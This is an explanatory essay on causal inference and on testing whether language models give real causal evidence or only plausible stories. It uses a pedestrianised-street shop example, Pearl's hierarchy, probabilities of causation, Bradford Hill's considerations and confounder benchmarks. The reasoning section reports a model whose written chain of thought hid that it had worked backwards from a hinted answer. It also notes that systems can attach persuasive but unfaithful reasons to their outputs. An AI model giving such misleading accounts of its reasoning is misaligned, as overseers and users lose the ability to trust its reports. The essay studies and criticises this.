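# Testing whether language models separate causal evidence from a plausible story

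## The question "why did it happen?" and two ways to get it wrong

People ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, why a firm failed, a patient got worse or a market fell. A good answer rests on causal evidence, which is information that helps show whether the outcome would have been different without the supposed cause. A model can also produce a plausible story, which links events in a believable order whether or not there is evidence that one caused the other. The two can look identical, and researchers have built various tests to find out which one a model is giving.

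Suppose a town council closes a shopping street to cars. Some months later a shop on the street shuts for good, and a former customer asks a model why. The tempting answer is that the shop's customers came by car and went elsewhere once they could not park, so the shop was bound to close.

That answer is plausible and may be right, but it goes well beyond what the customer supplied, which was two facts and their order. It treats the earlier event as the cause of the later one. The words "bound to" also make the outcome sound inevitable, though it may have been quite uncertain in the spring. Psychologists call this mistake hindsight bias when it comes from knowing how things turned out.

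A model can make either error without the other, though they are easy to confuse because a smooth story makes both at once. Suppose the shop closed because the landlord doubled the rent, and would have closed even if the street had stayed open to cars. A model that blames pedestrianisation, but adds that nobody could have been sure of the result and that a decent Christmas might have saved the shop, is wrong about the cause but right about the uncertainty. Now suppose the lost parking did close the shop, and the model has good evidence for this. If it then calls the closure inevitable, when most shops in the same position survived, it has identified the cause but overstated how likely the closure was.

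The two claims can conflict. If the shop was going to close whatever the council did, pedestrianisation at most brought the date forward. Blaming the council is consistent with saying the shop was bound to close once the cars were gone, but not with saying it was doomed anyway. So a test that gives an explanation of the closure one overall mark will not show which error a model made, or whether it made both.

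### Four other accounts of the same two facts

Suppose a retail park opened on the edge of town the year before, and trade in the centre fell. The council pedestrianised the street in the hope of bringing people back, and the same fall in trade put the shop out of business. The retail park is then a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can create a correlation between them. If this happened in many towns, pedestrianised streets would lose more shops than other streets, and a reader of the statistics could easily conclude that pedestrianisation had closed them.

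Causation could also be reversed, with the shop's coming closure making way for the pedestrianisation. Perhaps the shop's owner had led the opposition to the scheme for years. In January the owner told the council that the shop would not renew its lease, the opposition collapsed, and the scheme went through. The shop still closed after the cars had gone, so the order of visible events fits the explanation that pedestrianisation caused the closure. Reverse causation is easy to miss when people can foresee an outcome, or decide on it, long before it happens.

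Selection determines which cases the person asking hears about. Car-free streets are controversial, so a local newspaper may run a story whenever a shop on one of them shuts, and ignore the shops that shut elsewhere or stay open. Its readers will conclude that shops close more often on car-free streets, even if the closure rate is the same all over town. Selection probably deserves extra attention with language models, because they learn from what people chose to write down.

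The timing could also be a coincidence. Small shops often close for reasons unrelated to the road outside, and some will happen to close in the months after a council changes something. With only one street and one shop, coincidence is hard to rule out. Details such as the empty parking bays or the owner watching the door make the story more vivid, but they don't make coincidence any less likely.

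### What the question asks for

The facts that would help depend on what the customer wants to know. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, each with its own notation. Here, x stands for "the council pedestrianises the street", x′ for "the cars stay", y for "the shop closes" and y′ for "the shop stays open".

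| Kind of question | Asked about the shop | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association: what goes with what | Do shops on car-free streets close more often? | P(y \| x) |
| Intervention: what happens if we act | If the council pedestrianises the next street, how likely is a shop there to close? | P(y \| do(x)) |
| Counterfactual: what would have happened otherwise | Would this shop still be open had the cars stayed? | P(y′ with x′ \| x, y) |

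The "do" in the second row marks the difference between finding a street without cars and making it so. Pearl's own example is a firm that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Old sales records do not settle this, because earlier price rises took place in market conditions of their own. Councils, likewise, do not pick streets at random. If lost trade, z, were the only confounder, an analyst could compare streets that had lost the same amount of trade and then average over those comparisons:

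P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summing over the values of z.

The argument depends on the assumption in the word "only". As Pearl points out, the data in this set-up can neither confirm nor refute that assumption, so it has to come from knowledge of how streets, shops and councils work.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that for almost all systems, in a technical sense, data at one level of the hierarchy leave questions at higher levels open. More data of the same kind do not help, but partial knowledge of the mechanisms does, such as a diagram of which factors influence which. Much of causal inference consists of working out which questions such knowledge can help answer.

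The customer's question belongs in the bottom row of the table, and even an excellent experiment could not answer it. If councils drew lots to decide which streets to close to cars, the results would show what pedestrianisation does to shops in general, but nobody can rerun the same year for this shop with the traffic put back. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that some writers doubt whether statements about what would have happened otherwise are meaningful, but courts rely on them. Pearl notes that in a civil case the defendant is responsible for an injury if it is more likely than not that the injury would not have occurred without the defendant's action.

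Pearl also used the hierarchy in 2018 to argue that the learning systems then in use, which took in purely statistical information, could not answer questions above the first level. Language models complicate that argument because the text they learn from includes reports of experiments and a great deal of other people's causal reasoning. Researchers therefore have to test how well these models answer causal questions rather than infer it from the hierarchy.

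The customer has also left a contrast unstated, as people usually do when they ask why. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) illustrates this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked him why he robbed banks, he famously replied, "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact, and the alternative that did not happen the foil.

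"Why did the shop close?" has several possible foils. The customer might mean close rather than survive, or close rather than move to cheaper premises. They might also be comparing cases, asking why this shop closed when the bakery next door did not. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats this as a separate type of question. Pedestrianisation might explain why the shop closed rather than survived, but it cannot by itself explain why the shop closed and the bakery did not, since both lost car traffic on the same day. That explanation also needs a fact about the shop, perhaps that it sold heavy goods.

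The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that most authors in the area think all why-questions work this way. It notes that some hold that people also ask plain why-questions out of curiosity, and that these call for an unbroken causal chain leading up to the event. On that view, a narrative is the right form of answer, but every link in it must still be causal.

Listeners usually have to guess the foil, meaning the alternative that a "why" question contrasts with what happened, and their guess depends partly on the outcome. Besch and Gerstenberg gave people 15 short scenarios and found that their choice of foil correlated at 0.82 with what others who knew the outcome thought could have happened instead, but at only 0.58 with what people expected before they knew the outcome. A test that doesn't specify the foil may therefore penalize a model for giving a good answer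 to a different question. In the shop example, the question is why the shop closed rather than survived.

### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model first learns to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. They improve as training on a vast amount of text repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output. The weights come to reflect patterns in the text, but the model doesn't store copies of the text to consult.

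A model at this stage continues text but is not very good at answering questions, so developers train it further. OpenAI (2023) describes how people write sample answers and rate the model's answers, and how developers then train the model on both the samples and the ratings. Anthropic (2026) reports the same broad sequence for its current Claude models, with the later stage intended to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits a written statement of values.

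Neither stage guarantees that a model weighs evidence before it explains something. Text about failed shops tends to follow a familiar order: a change on the street, fewer customers, then closure. A model that has learned this order can reproduce it. People who rate answers can see whether an explanation is clear and believable, but they often can't check whether it is true of the case at hand. A model could write an equally fluent paragraph about the opposite outcome, in which people lingered once the cars were gone and the shop had its best year. Fluent explanations can still be right, since the patterns in text include a lot of sound causal knowledge, but fluency doesn't distinguish the true explanations from the false ones.

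Wang (2026) makes a similar point in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* about models that explain people's choices. A system can predict a choice from correlations and then attach a persuasive reason to it. If readers find the reason convincing, that shows the system is good at producing reasons, but not that the reason reflects what produced the choice. Wang writes about human decisions, but the argument also applies fairly easily to shops.

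A model may also answer from remembered knowledge, meaning what it learned in training rather than what the prompt tells it. Researchers also call this knowledge parametric, after the model's parameters, or weights. The invented shop does not appear in any training text, but a real retail chain that collapsed some years ago very likely does, along with journalists' explanations of why it failed. A model asked to explain the collapse may repeat one of those explanations. A model asked to judge the chain's prospects only from accounts that predate the collapse may still use its knowledge that the chain failed.

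A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing, which limits what the model can remember. Developers publish these dates. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which Anthropic expects the model to know events well. Both are June 2026 for that model, which was released in September 2026.

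A model's knowledge cutoff can be blurry. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the points at which their answers got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such points, in February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy knowledge in between. Asking a model for its cutoff is not reliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, although its answers did not get worse until late 2024. A model that can search the web may also find out about events after its cutoff.

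In these tests, a researcher changes part of the prompt, such as the evidence, the story or the ending, and looks at how the answer changes. This does not reveal how the model arrived at its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the inner workings of models are still poorly understood, and that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

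Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is not necessarily a record of how they reached the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) calls such text plausible if it convinces a reader and sets out a valid route to the answer, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem along with the hint that the answer was 4. The written steps looked like an ordinary solution, but an analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

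If a model writes that it has considered whether the rent could explain the shop's closure, that sentence doesn't show that the rent affected its answer. To find out, a tester has to change the stated rent and ask again.

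## What would show that one event caused another

Nobody can rerun the shop's year with one fact changed, the way a tester can change one fact in a prompt and ask a model again. So evidence about why the shop closed has to come from other shops or from the details of how this one failed.

### Two outcomes, one of them hidden

Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes, which are what would happen to the same case with and without the supposed cause. In the shop example, Y(x) is the outcome if the council pedestrianises the street, and Y(x′) is the outcome if the cars stay. Each is 1 if the shop closes within a year and 0 if it stays open. The effect of the scheme on that shop is Y(x) − Y(x′). It is 1 if the scheme closes a shop that would otherwise have survived, 0 if it changes nothing, and −1 if it saves a shop that would otherwise have closed. We can only ever observe one of the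 two outcomes for any one shop.

The idea comes from a 1923 Polish paper by Splawa-Neyman, translated into English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1990). He gave every plot in a field a "potential yield" for each variety a farmer might sow there. The farmer sows one variety per plot and so sees only one of that plot's potential yields. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls the inability to observe more than one of the possible outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference, and credits the statistician Donald Rubin with first applying Splawa-Neyman's idea to causation in general.

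Holland describes two ways to deal with the missing outcome. One is to assume that something else can stand in for it. When someone flicks a switch and the light comes on, they conclude that the switch did it because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That assumption is reasonable unless the light was already flickering. For the shop, the stand-in might be its own takings in the previous year, or those of the bakery next door. But trade in the centre may already have been falling, and the bakery may depend less on customers who drive, since bread is easy to carry home.

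The other way is to estimate the average effect across many shops instead of the effect on a single one. If councils chose the streets by lot, the two groups of shops would otherwise differ only by chance, and the difference between their closure rates would estimate the average effect. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot from case to case, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to a particular case.

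Two founders of modern statistics, Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher, argued over a version of this in 1935. According to Holland, Neyman took "no effect" to mean that a treatment made no difference on average, while Fisher took it to mean that the treatment made no difference to any plot. A scheme that closes ten shops and saves ten others has no effect in Neyman's sense, but it does in Fisher's because it changes what happens to each shop.

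### What 600 shops can show

Suppose someone collects a year of data on shop closures in many towns. On pedestrianised streets, 90 of 300 shops (30%) closed, compared with 60 of 300 (20%) on other streets. If the streets to pedestrianise had been chosen at random, the natural estimate would be that pedestrianisation causes ten extra closures per 100 shops.

Councils choose streets for reasons, though, so it makes sense to split the shops by how their street was doing before any scheme began.

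| Street beforehand | Pedestrianised | Cars stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | 80 of 200 closed (40%) | 40 of 100 closed (40%) |
| Thriving | 10 of 100 closed (10%) | 20 of 200 closed (10%) |
| All streets | 90 of 300 closed (30%) | 60 of 300 closed (20%) |

Pedestrianisation now makes no difference on either kind of street. The bottom row shows a gap because councils mostly pedestrianised declining streets, where shops close more often anyway. Half of the 600 shops are on declining streets, so averaging over the two kinds gives a closure rate of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, with or without cars. If the two groups of shops differ in no other way, the average effect is zero.

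The same totals therefore fit either a ten-point effect or no average effect. If a model receives only the bottom row, its response should include a question about how the councils chose their streets.

The split uses the state of the street *before* the scheme because the scheme itself may have driven some streets into decline. Sorting shops by how the street was doing afterwards would then hide part of the damage.

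### From shops in general to this shop

Even perfect figures of this kind would show only whether pedestrianisation tends to close shops, but the customer asked whether it closed this one. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, treat these as separate problems. The first is a question about the effects of causes, and the second, which concerns a closure that has already happened, is a question about the causes of effects.

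Their example is a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not established that Lipitor can cause diabetes at the three lower doses, but it was prepared to consider the claim for the 80 mg dose. In the two individual cases selected for closer attention, it found that the plaintiffs could not establish that the drug had caused their diabetes.

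The question about an individual case is odd because the customer already knows that the cars went and that the shop closed, and is unsure only whether the first caused the second. A forecaster, by contrast, doesn't know whether a shop will close.

Of the 150 shops that closed, 90 were on pedestrianised streets, so the chance that a closed shop stood on a pedestrianised street is 60%. This is not the chance that pedestrianisation closed any one of them, because the figure would be the same if the scheme had closed no shops. Treating one as the other is the kind of reasoning that *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) finds in Laplace, who used Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, to get from an event to the probabilities of its causes.

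An open "why?" question is even harder to answer. *Reverse Causal Questions* (2013), a political scientist's post about Malaysia's 2013 general election, draws on "Why ask why?", a paper by the statistician Andrew Gelman and the economist Guido Imbens. Gelman and Imbens argue that a question like "what explains this election?" generally has no well-defined answer, even with all possible data. One reason, according to Holland, is that there is no obvious place to stop when naming causes. People say that bacteria cause a disease, then that the toxins do, then that certain chemical reactions do.

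Gelman and Imbens still think such questions are worth asking, because they lead researchers to look for something missing from their model. Someone sees the gap between 30% and 20%, asks why, and learns about the state of the street. A plausible story is useful at this stage because it suggests what to check next.

"Did pedestrianisation close this shop?" is much better defined than "why did it close?", provided the person asking specifies a period and an alternative to the scheme. Dawid and Musio point out that if the outcome is death, it makes no sense to ask whether someone would never have died without a drug. Every shop closes eventually too, so the question has to cover a set period, such as the year after the scheme. The alternative matters because keeping all the cars is different from banning them only at weekends.

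### The probability of necessity

With those details fixed, the customer's question has a number for an answer. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome which followed a supposed cause would not have occurred without it. In the notation already used for counterfactual questions:

PN = P(y′ with x′ | x, y)

The customer knows that the council pedestrianised the street (x) and that the shop closed (y), so these facts go to the right of the bar. The customer wants to know whether the shop would have stayed open (y′) if the cars had stayed (x′), and this goes to the left.

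Since nobody sees both outcomes for one shop, closure rates usually can't fix this number, but they can limit it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates originally from 2000, give the limits for data without confounding:

max(0, [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(y′ | x′) / P(y | x))

Here P(y | x) is the closure rate on pedestrianised streets, P(y | x′) is the closure rate on streets that kept cars, and P(y′ | x′) is the survival rate on streets that kept cars. "Max" and "min" mean the larger and the smaller of the two values in the brackets, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

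Suppose the streets to pedestrianise were in fact chosen at random, so that the closure rates of 30% and 20% are free of confounding. The lower limit is (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.3, or one third. The upper limit is the smaller of 1 and 0.8 / 0.3, which is 1. Out of a hundred shops, thirty would close if the cars went and twenty would close if the cars stayed. The limits differ because these figures don't show how many shops would close in both cases.

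| Per 100 shops | Close either way | Close only if the cars go | Close only if the cars stay | Survive either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrianisation never saves a shop | 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Pedestrianisation saves as many as the figures allow | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Both rows produce the same closure rates. In the top row, ten of the thirty shops that closed would have survived if the cars had stayed, so PN is one third. In the bottom row, all thirty would have survived, so PN is 1. Any value in between is also possible. If pedestrianisation saves *s* shops in every hundred, PN is (10 + *s*) / 30.

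PN is thus exactly one third only if pedestrianisation never saves a shop. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It may be reasonable for a poison, but it seems much less so for pedestrianisation, because some shops probably gain from people strolling past. If the scheme saves more than five shops in every hundred, a given closed shop would more likely than not have survived had the street stayed open to cars.

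In another town, 95% of shops close on pedestrianised streets and 60% close elsewhere, again without confounding. The limits are 0.35 / 0.95 and 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.37 and 0.42. The range is narrow because only five in a hundred shops on pedestrianised streets survive, so at most five can have survived because of the scheme. A shop on a pedestrianised street in this town was very likely to close, but it would probably have closed anyway.

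Tian and Pearl report that courts have often asked whether the exposure more than doubled the risk, because PN must then be above one half. Dawid and Musio add that if the risk less than doubles, PN could be above or below one half. For example, pedestrianisation multiplies the risk by 1.5 in the first town and by about 1.6 in the second. It could be responsible for every closure on the first town's pedestrianised streets, but it is responsible for fewer than half of those in the second.

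### What a good answer can claim

If the streets were chosen by lottery, a model could tell the customer that losing the cars raised the risk of closure from about 20% to about 30%, and that the chance the shop would have survived otherwise is at least one in three and possibly much higher. Giving a single figure would require an assumption about how many shops the scheme saves, which the model should state. An answer that gives the range is also easier to check than one that only names a cause.

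If the model has only the totals and no information on how councils chose the streets, it can't conclude that PN is at least one in three. Tian and Pearl show that observational figures alone place no limit on PN. Splitting the shops by street doesn't establish that minimum either. On declining streets, 40% of shops closed both with and without the scheme, so the limits on PN are 0 and 1. The scheme might have changed nothing, or it might have closed some shops and saved as many others.

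A closure rate of 30% does not support "bound to close", even if PN is 1. Tian and Pearl also define the probability of sufficiency, which here is the chance that a shop that stayed open with cars would have closed without them. In the unconfounded example, it lies between 12.5% (10/80) and 37.5% (30/80). So even if pedestrianisation caused every closure, most of the shops that survived with cars would also have survived without them.

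Potential outcomes can give the opposite impression, because they fix what happens to each shop once the cars have gone. Dawid and Musio think it is usually more sensible to let these outcomes vary from one occasion to the next, so the same shop might have survived the same year with better luck. If this shop had debts that made closure almost certain, those debts are the evidence that it was "bound to close", and a model that makes this claim should cite them.

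### Judging a single case anyway

Historians and courts may find this unhelpful. A historian explaining the outbreak of a war doesn't have 300 similar wars to count, and a judge can't settle a case with a range from one third to 1. Both have to judge single cases, and people who ask models why something happened usually want a judgment about a single case too.

Courts deal with uncertainty about causation partly through the more-likely-than-not rule for civil cases. The rule is satisfied when the entire range of estimated probabilities that one event caused the other is above one half. If the range straddles one half, the court has to decide by who carries the burden of proof. This is a sensible way to end a dispute, but the verdict will sound more certain than the evidence behind it.

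A second kind of data is sometimes enough to show that one event caused another, as in an invented lawsuit that Tian and Pearl describe. In a trial of a drug, 16 patients in every thousand die with it and 14 die without it, which suggests that the drug causes only an eighth of the deaths among people who take it. Among 2,000 patients who choose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of the 1,000 users die and so do 28 of the 1,000 non-users. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died already account for all of those deaths so, sampling error aside, both users who died would have lived without the drug.

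Details of the individual case also help. Suppose again that the streets were chosen by lot, and that half of the shops sell heavy goods. Of those shops, 50% close without cars and 20% close with them. For the other shops, the rates are 10% and 20%. The overall rates are still 30% and 20%, but for a closed furniture shop PN is now at least 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6, so "probably" is a fair answer. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, uses background measurements of this sort to derive narrower limits on PN, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them using partial knowledge of which factors influence which.

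Evidence about mechanism concerns the steps between the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose pedestrianisation can close a shop only by driving customers away. Half of all shops lose many customers when the street is pedestrianised, compared with a quarter when cars stay. Half of the shops that lose many customers close, compared with a tenth of the rest. These rates again produce closure rates of 30% with pedestrianisation and 20% without. Under the independence assumptions that Dawid and Musio make for such chains, knowing the rates for each step lowers the upper bound on PN from 1 to about 0.92 and leaves the lower bound at one third.

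The shop's own sales records are more informative. If they show a large loss of customers, PN is between 0.4 and 1. The lower bound is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, because at least half of the shops that lost customers would have kept them if the cars had still been there, and at least 80% of those that then closed would have survived if they had kept their customers. If the records show no such loss, PN is at most 0.5. The records are causal evidence because, unlike a description of the owner watching the door, they could have contradicted the story about parking.

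Timing can rule out a cause, and is one of the considerations epidemiologists take from the statistician Austin Bradford Hill. If the owner gave notice on the lease before anyone had proposed the scheme, the scheme didn't prompt the decision. A steady two-year decline in weekly takings that continues at the same pace after the street closes to cars is evidence against the scheme being the cause. A sudden drop in the week the barriers went up suggests it was, especially if takings held steady on the next street. Neither pattern is conclusive, since a rival shop could have opened in the same week.

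The probability of necessity (PN) can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the landlord doubled the rent in the month the cars went, and either change would have closed the shop by itself. The shop would have closed without the scheme or without the rent rise, so PN is zero for both. Few people would conclude that neither had anything to do with it. Dawid and Musio note that the law has to deal with many cases of competing causes, and they think general accounts of causation are not yet mature enough to handle them. In such a case, a model would do better to say that either change was enough than to pick the one that makes the better story.

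## Bradford Hill's nine considerations and how models apply them

Researchers can't randomly assign people to smoke, so they often have to judge from an association whether one thing causes another. In *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture on work-related illness, Hill (1965) listed nine things to consider before making that judgment, and epidemiologists still use the list. A fluent writer can satisfy about a third of the considerations without any new data.

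Hill avoided the philosophy of causation. For his purposes, A causes B if changing A would change how often B happens. In Pearl's terms, this is a question about intervention, not about why a particular smoker fell ill. Hill also assumed that the association between A and B was already too clear-cut to be due to chance.

| Consideration | Question | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | Smokers die of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers |
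| Consistency | Do different studies find it in different ways? | 29 retrospective and 7 prospective studies found it |
| Specificity | Does it hold only for certain people and diseases? | The excess is far larger for lung cancer than for other causes of death |
| Temporality | Which came first? | Prospective studies record smoking first and count deaths later |
| Gradient | Does more of the cause go with more of the effect? | The death rate rises with the number of cigarettes smoked daily |
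| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Smoke reaches the lungs |
| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit other known facts? | Smoking and lung cancer rose over the same generation |
| Experiment | Does removing the cause reduce the effect? | Does lung cancer become rarer among people who stop smoking? |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Soot gave chimney sweeps cancer |

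The smoking entries for temporality, plausibility and analogy are illustrations that Hill did not use.

### What someone has to observe

Hill put strength first because only a strong confounder could explain away a strong association. Among doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24 and 2.27 for 25 or more. The smokers' rates are about 8, 20 and 32 times the non-smokers' rate. If another habit were the real cause, it would have to track the amount smoked so closely that someone should have noticed it. Hill found it much easier to imagine diet or lack of exercise explaining smokers' extra deaths from coronary thrombosis, because their death rate from that disease was at most double that of non-smokers.

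Consistency helps most when the studies could have gone wrong in different ways. Hill describes researchers who ask patients awaiting ulcer surgery about recent crises at home, and compare them with hernia patients. Someone whose marriage has just collapsed must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but can put off a hernia operation. So the ulcer patients will report more crises however many times researchers repeat the study, even if crises don't cause ulcers.

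Hill thought that experiments might provide the strongest support for causation. For instance, a factory could reduce the dust in a workshop and see whether the workers' illness rate falls.

Judging specificity also requires counting, because it depends on outcomes that nobody asked about. Hill's example is a Welsh nickel refinery with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected at national rates, and 11 died of nasal sinus cancer, compared with a fraction of one. Causes other than cancer killed 67, slightly fewer than the 72 expected. A confounder such as poverty would probably have raised deaths from those other causes too.

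Temporality is easy for a model to claim because people who ask why something happened have usually put the events in order already. But the order of the underlying changes is sometimes hard to establish. As Hill notes, a peculiar diet may lead to a slow disease, or the early stages of the disease may lead to the diet.

### What a fluent writer can supply

Plausibility, coherence and analogy require no new observations. The story about the shop and its lost parking is plausible because drivers who can't park go elsewhere. It is coherent with what people know about struggling high streets, and there is surely an analogous town that lost shops after banning cars. But the opposite story, in which the shop thrives without the cars, also meets all three considerations, so they can't show which one happened.

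Hill was convinced that nobody can require a causal claim to be plausible, because plausibility depends on what people know at the time. He quotes a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd to blame typhus on the vermin aboard an emigrant ship, though lice do spread typhus.

He gave analogy a modest role as well. After thalidomide and rubella, he would have accepted "slighter but similar evidence" that another drug or virus was harmful in pregnancy. The analogy reduces the amount of evidence needed but does not replace it. Coherence is mainly a reason to reject causal claims that seriously conflict with known facts. It is a weak test of a story whose author could leave out the conflicting facts.

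### Hill's warning and later criticism

Hill did not believe in hard-and-fast rules of evidence, and wrote of his nine viewpoints that "none can be required as a sine qua non". He wanted people to ask whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect.

Many people have used the list as a checklist anyway. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* gives one point for each consideration satisfied, and treats a total of 1 to 3 as low confidence in causation, 4 to 6 as moderate and 7 to 9 as high. On that scale the parking story could score 4, for plausibility, coherence, analogy and the order of events, which would count as moderate confidence even if no one had compared any streets.

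Höfler (2005) argues in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* that some of the considerations become less useful as the system under study gets more complex, because they depend on many "what if" questions. This seems a serious problem when applying them to shops, which depend on a whole local economy.

Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, assess each consideration and find little use for coherence or analogy. They are also wary of gradients. In their example, heavier drinkers have more tuberculosis, but overcrowding may increase with both drinking and tuberculosis. The shop example has the same problem. If councils restrict traffic most on the streets in steepest decline, closures will rise with the severity of the restrictions even if the restrictions have no effect.

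They argue that specificity is rare because most causes have many effects and most effects have many causes. They suggest checking an outcome that the supposed cause can't affect, which epidemiologists call a negative control. For example, a study of whether drinking causes tuberculosis could also check for head lice, which overcrowding can cause but drinking can't. If drinkers still have more head lice after researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the result for tuberculosis is suspect too.

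### When a mechanism counts as evidence

Much of the case against plausibility concerns mechanisms that someone has only imagined, and observed mechanisms deserve more weight. Hill cited changes in the lining of smokers' airways, and substances from cigarette smoke that caused skin cancer in laboratory animals. He thought such findings could enormously strengthen a causal claim, but that their absence could not cancel out what researchers had seen in people.

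According to *A matter of trust*, toxicologists use a modified version of Hill's list to judge each link in the chain from a chemical to the harm it may do. Each link then needs its own evidence, so a plausible account of the whole chain isn't enough.

Research on fine particles in the air is one example. *Invisible exposure, visible harm*, a review of air pollution and heart disease, cites controlled experiments in which breathing polluted air had acute effects on people's blood vessels and clotting. The causal case also rests on animal experiments, dose-response gradients, consistent findings across populations, and places where deaths fell after pollution did. A re-analysis of one such case, Ireland's coal bans, found clear reductions in respiratory deaths but less evidence of a fall in cardiovascular deaths once it allowed for existing trends. The American Heart Association and the US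 Environmental Protection Agency have nonetheless concluded that the particles cause cardiovascular harm.

A known mechanism can also count against a causal claim. *Large Language Models as Co-Pilots for Causal Inference in Medical Studies* (Alaa, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) discusses an observational study of the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid in which treated patients did better than untreated ones from the start. The drug takes a few days to work, so the early gap suggests the two groups already differed.

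### The E-value

Hill's argument from strength can be put in numbers. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if a hidden factor explained all of smokers' ninefold risk of lung cancer, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a factor.

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, extends this reasoning. It measures how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome to explain away an association. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

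E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

Shops on pedestrianised streets closed 1.5 times as often as other shops, so the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.37. For a ninefold risk, the E-value is about 17.5.

The formula comes from a limit on how large a risk ratio one confounder can create. If a factor is *a* times as common on pedestrianised streets and multiplies the risk of closure by *b*, the limit is *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1). When *a* and *b* are equal, the limit reaches 1.5 at 2.37. If both links are weaker than that, the factor can't explain the whole gap. If only one is weaker, the factor can still explain it if the other is strong enough. Among the 600 shops, those on pedestrianised streets were twice as likely to be on a street already in decline, and shops on declining streets closed four times as often. The limit is then 8/5, or 1.6, so decline could account for the entire ratio of 1.5,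 and in this case it did.

The E-value does not show whether such a confounder exists. It is calculated only from the risk ratio, so it would still be 2.37 for the shops if councils had chosen the streets by lottery. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists this among the critiques of the E-value, calling it "just a monotone transformation of the risk ratio". The E-value also does not account for reverse causation or biased selection of cases. Somebody who knows the towns still has to judge whether a confounder of the required strength is likely.

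### Testing models on confounders

Few researchers have tested models on Hill's scheme as a whole. Most tests cover one part of a causal assessment, such as naming confounders, and compare a model's answers with experts' answers.

An early example used the Coronary Drug Project, a randomised trial for men who had survived a heart attack. In the placebo group, the death rate was 13.1 percentage points lower among men who took their pills as instructed than among men who didn't. Placebo pills presumably don't prevent deaths, so most of that gap must come from confounders. In 1980, researchers adjusted for the factors they had chosen, but this only reduced the gap to 9.4 points. Later teams chose better factors, used better statistical methods, and reduced it to 2.5 points.

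In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 172 variables. The list mixed confounders chosen by experts with variables that experts had dropped or never selected, such as blood type and hair loss. Claude did fairly well when the researchers asked separately whether a variable was related to pill-taking and to death. It labelled the experts' confounders as confounders 80–86% of the time. However, a model can reach a high rate by labelling nearly every variable a confounder, and Claude also gave that label to 65–74% of the variables that the experts had rejected.

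Reordering the multiple-choice options also switched some variables from never being labeled a confounder to always being labeled one, or the reverse. This happened to 16.3% of the variables for GPT-4o and 4.6% for Claude. Huntington-Klein and Murray concede that a model's answer isn't proven wrong by differing from the experts' answer. But they think the inconsistency makes it less likely that the models' answers reflected knowledge the experts lacked, and this seems right.

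Researchers could also use the placebo group to check a model's list of confounders without relying on expert opinion. They could adjust for the confounders on the list and see how close the gap comes to zero, which would test whether the list works and not just whether it resembles the experts' list.

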